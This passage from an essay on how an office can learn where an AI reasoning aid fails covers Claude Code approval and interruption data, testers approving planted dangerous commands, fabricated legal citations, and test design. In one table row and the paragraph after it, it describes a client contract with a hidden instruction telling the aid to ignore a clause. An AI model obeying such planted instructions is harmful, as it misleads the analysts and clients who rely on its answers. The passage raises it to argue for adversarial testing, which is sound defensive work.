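Better data on long-term use comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person to approve some of the steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes Anthropic's analysis of its own coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

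Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That would be close to calibrated reliance. But a person who no longer approves each step can object only by interrupting, so the higher rate doesn't show that she catches more errors. People who disliked the tool had also probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

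A more direct test gives less reason for optimism. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% could be sensible if nearly all the commands are safe, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

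The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to support an automated check that it was about to make standard. But the setting alone does not easily explain a fall from 17% to 5% within one session, unless the people who saw the command late differed from the others. De Jong (2026) warns in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that prompts meant to make people think may lose their effect in the same way, as people learn to respond without thinking.

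The office should therefore not put an "I have checked this" box under each of its 500 weekly answers, because analysts would probably soon tick it without looking. A request to check 20 selected answers might get more attention, since Claude Code users push back more on plans, which come up less often and take some judgment.

### Fabricated citations in court

Knowing about a failure is not enough to prevent it. Lawyers still cite invented cases, even though a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The sanctions were widely publicized, and the error is about the easiest kind to check, since anyone can look up whether a case exists. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had expected the publicity to keep many lawyers from making similar mistakes and now calls that assumption naive.

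Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that involve such material. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, reports 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database gained about 20 cases a week in the second half of 2025 and has gained about 35 a week since.

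Some of those entries may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* counts 526 US cases from the same database in all of 2025 and 574 in the first half of 2026. The database leaves out fake citations that no court noticed and includes a few decisions with unconfirmed allegations of AI use.

These are counts of errors, not error rates. If lawyers and litigants now draft three times as many filings with AI, twice as many cases would mean that the error rate had fallen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That rise is much too small to explain a doubling, but the survey covers one small group and doesn't measure how much each person uses AI. Judges are also checking for these errors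 more closely than they were in 2023. So the counts can't show whether publicity reduced the error rate, only that it came nowhere near ending the problem.

One reason is that new people keep arriving. About 60% of the US cases involve people who represent themselves, and they may never have heard of the 2023 case. Newcomers to an office are in the same position.

Lawyers have less of an excuse. Ott (2026) writes in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* that "every lawyer knows" the story by now. If the 60% share held in the first half of 2026, roughly 230 cases still came from people who were not representing themselves, presumably mostly lawyers.

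A New York trademark case shows that a warning can fail even when a judge addresses it to one person. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer who filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation. The court warned him, and he then filed another brief with an invented case. He admitted that he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026 and in October ordered him to pay nearly $39,000.

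Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order citing a nonexistent appeal decision after a law clerk used an AI tool. An appeals court took the case away from him in October 2026.

Better tools have reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. It also mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

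A program that looks up every citation would work better than another warning, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to be careful. Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, builds free tools for checking AI's legal work against court records. But invented cases make up only 53% of the 3,609 errors in the analysis that Legal Reader describes. Another 20% are false quotations, and a program could find most of those too. The remaining quarter or so are mostly misdescriptions of real cases, and somebody has to read the case to notice them.

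### Finding failures by test

An organization can look for a tool's failures before anyone relies on it, most easily by asking it past questions whose answers are known. An office that has written memos for years can give the aid 300 questions that a tax authority or a court later settled and have its answers within a day. Comparing each answer with the file takes perhaps two minutes instead of ten.

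The office has to drop settled questions that are out of date or that the vendor may have used in training, as it does with the questions saved for updates. Settled questions are also probably easier than average, because the hard ones are still in dispute.

A silent trial avoids some of these problems by using current cases. The tool runs on every case, nobody sees its output, and the organization later compares that output with what people decided or what happened. Four US health systems ran Epic's old sepsis model this way alongside the new one. Hidden output also can't prompt the tests and drugs that make a sepsis alert look correct afterwards.

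Testing on every case also reveals failures that users would rarely report, such as the roughly 1,700 patients with sepsis whom Epic's first model missed in the Michigan study.

The office could run a silent trial for six weeks, in which the analysts answer their 3,000 questions by hand and the aid answers the same questions in the background. Suppose comparing two answers takes a minute, the aid is wrong 6% of the time and the analysts are wrong 4% of the time. Comparing all the answers would take 50 hours and produce about 300 disagreements, which would take another 50 hours to settle at ten minutes each. The total is 100 hours, compared with 500 hours to check every answer at ten minutes each.

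This method is quicker because it treats agreement between the aid and the analyst as proof that both are right, so the office would miss any error they share. It would also learn nothing about how analysts react to the aid, or about the questions they would ask only once they had it. Analysts would have to work without the aid for six weeks, which is a greater loss the better the aid is.

Forecasts are easy to score but slow to resolve. The office can avoid the wait by asking the aid about events that have already happened. The events must be more recent than the model's training data, and the aid must not be able to search for the outcome. If events the aid rates at 70% really happen only 60% of the time, the office would need about 170 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. At five forecasts a week, collecting them would take 34 weeks, plus the time until the last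 event. With past events it would take a few days, mostly spent writing the questions.

Pooled reports, such as Charlotin's database, cover cases that none of these tests includes. A manager can learn which kind of question to test from a single report by another office, and that can save more time than any of the other methods.

### From 500 hours to 10

Suppose the aid sometimes shifts the columns when it reads a scanned table and so takes a figure from the wrong year, which makes one answer in 1,000 wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing this error at least once, the office has to check about 3,000 randomly chosen answers, which takes 500 hours.

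Now suppose somebody suspects that scanned tables cause the error. Scanned tables appear in 2% of the questions, and all of these errors occur there, so the aid makes the mistake in 5% of the questions with a scanned table (0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05). Checking about 60 of those answers (3 / 0.05) gives a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. This takes 10 hours, or 2 if the correct figures are already on file.

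The work falls by a factor of 50 because the office ignores the 98% of questions where the failure never occurs. If the office guesses the wrong class of question, it finds nothing in the 10 hours.

| What the office tests | Error rate among the tested answers | Chance of seeing the error in 60 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned tables | 5% | 95% |
| All attachments (10% of questions, including every scanned table) | 1% | 45% |
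| A class that contains half of the errors (2% of questions) | 2.5% | 78% |
| A class that contains none of them | 0% | 0% |

Guessing where the tool fails is worthwhile for the office even if most guesses are wrong. If one guess in four is right, it will find one rare failure for about every 40 hours of work. If it has no idea where to look and divides all its questions into 50 equal classes, it needs 60 answers from each, which is again 3,000 in total.

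Random checking can also find failure modes that nobody has thought of. Checking the 3,000 random answers gives a 95% chance of seeing any given failure mode that occurs once in 1,000 answers, whereas checking the 60 scanned tables can reveal only problems with scanned tables. An office that expects many unrelated rare failures should do some of both.

Guesses about where an aid fails can come from the vendor, from other offices, or from general knowledge of language models, which suggests testing any aid on recent events, ambiguous names and missing sources. Many of the best guesses probably come from use, when an analyst notices a strange figure. If analysts notice one error in five, the office will wait ten weeks on average for somebody to notice a shifted column. Testing can't shorten that wait unless somebody thinks to test scanned tables before then, but it lets the office learn from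 one noticed error instead of several.

### The fastest way to learn each kind of failure

| Kind of failure | Example | Fastest way to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and checkable | Old thresholds after a rule change | Past questions with known answers |
| Frequent but hard to check | Leaving out the case that decides the question | A silent trial, or experts who answer a sample before they see the aid's answers |
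| Rare and checkable, in a class somebody suspects | Shifted columns in scanned tables | About 60 targeted questions |
| Rare and checkable, in a class nobody suspects | An error that only one office has met | Pooled reports, then a targeted test |
| Rare and hard to check | Poor judgment on an unusual problem | No fast way, so a second person reviews every important memo |
| Overconfident forecasts | Events given 70% that happen 60% of the time | About 170 settled forecasts |
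| Stable across versions | Confusing two agencies with one abbreviation | Teach it once and retest at each update |
| Specific to one version | Misreading dates on a particular form | Rerun the saved questions at each update |
| Caused by an adversary | A client's file with hidden instructions to the aid | People who try to trick the aid on purpose |

The arithmetic of rare failures doesn't apply to the last row, because it assumes that a failure has a fixed chance of occurring in each use. An adversary who discovers a one-in-a-million weakness can exploit it every time. If a client's contract contains a hidden instruction to ignore an unfavourable clause, the aid may still obey it after 3,000 correct answers about honest contracts. The office has to test the aid by attacking it, or hire someone to do so, and repeat the test after each update. Analysts can also read the original of any document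 whose author would benefit from a particular answer.

Rare failures that are hard to check are the worst case for an AI reasoning aid, because people may not recognize them even afterwards. Months of use would not help much with them either.

### Whether to start early

Some writers on AI for better reasoning, including some at the research organization Forethought, argue that organizations should adopt such tools early because trust and know-how take time to build. Others reply that lessons go out of date with each new model and that an organization can do its testing and training later. They disagree mostly about how much of what people learn still applies when the model changes.

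Starting early matters most for an organization that may suddenly need a very good aid. Suppose a ministry has to make decisions within days in an emergency, and an aid that could help has just come out. Officials who have never used one will either ignore it or accept all its answers. A ministry that already has test questions, someone responsible for its list of failures, and staff who check answers can test the new model in a couple of days and tell everyone where it fails.

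The longest one in 1,000 stretches that Claude Code ran without human intervention nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so most use of the tool didn't change. The Decoder reports Anthropic's argument that better models alone would have produced a jump at each release, so the steady rise in the longest stretches suggests that users were building up trust and setting harder tasks. At three sessions a working day, a user takes about a year to reach the 750 sessions at which people approve much more.

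People also need more than access to a good model to use it well. de Jong cites a trial in which doctors with access to a language model diagnosed no better than doctors without it, although the model alone did better than the doctors. People might need long experience with a model, but training might be enough.

One argument for waiting is that the tools change quickly. If a new version comes out every seven weeks, an office that begins a year early will work with about seven versions, and much of what it learns about each will soon be useless. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and reports that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. People who had become good at such repairs needed that skill less. Some of the fall may have another cause, because the share of sessions spent on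 writing and data analysis doubled over the same period.

The study also suggests that people's knowledge of their own field matters a great deal. In comparisons of sessions of the same kind, value and month, novices at the task reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, and people with intermediate or better knowledge in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still succeeded. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Being a programmer mattered much less. An analyst can gain expertise in pension law without using the aid, so this evidence suggests that she loses little by waiting to use it.

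In the study, an AI model judged both the person's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made the person look more expert. The study also did not measure how long each person had used the tool, so it can't show that experience with the tool matters less than knowledge of the field.

Early use can also teach bad habits, as it did with the testers who approved more dangerous commands as a session went on. De Jong asks whether professionals who routinely review an AI system's suggestions keep the judgment they need to review them, and finds that most studies cover a single session, which is too short to tell. A study of chess players that he cites found that some improved with AI feedback and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use it.

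An office that waits until it needs the aid could prepare fairly quickly. A six-week silent trial would take 100 hours, testing ten suspected classes another 100, and training the analysts 40. In total, that is 12 hours for each of the 20 analysts, spread over about two months. The argument for starting years ahead looks weak for an office that can choose when to start, since two months is a short delay there, but it is far too long for the ministry in an emergency.

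Much of the preparation doesn't require anyone to rely on the aid, however. While analysts still work by hand, an office can collect test questions from its own memos, decide how to record failures and write training exercises. These will stay useful through many models, as long as somebody updates the answers when the rules change. When a new model comes out, running 300 saved questions and comparing the answers takes about 10 hours.

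The office could also let four analysts use the aid on ordinary work. At 100 questions a week, and if they noticed errors at the usual rate, they would catch a mistake about a recent rule change roughly every five weeks. They would catch a shifted column only about once a year, so the office would still depend on tests and on reports from others to find rare failures. If the aid turned out to be no good, the office would have to retrain four people instead of 20.
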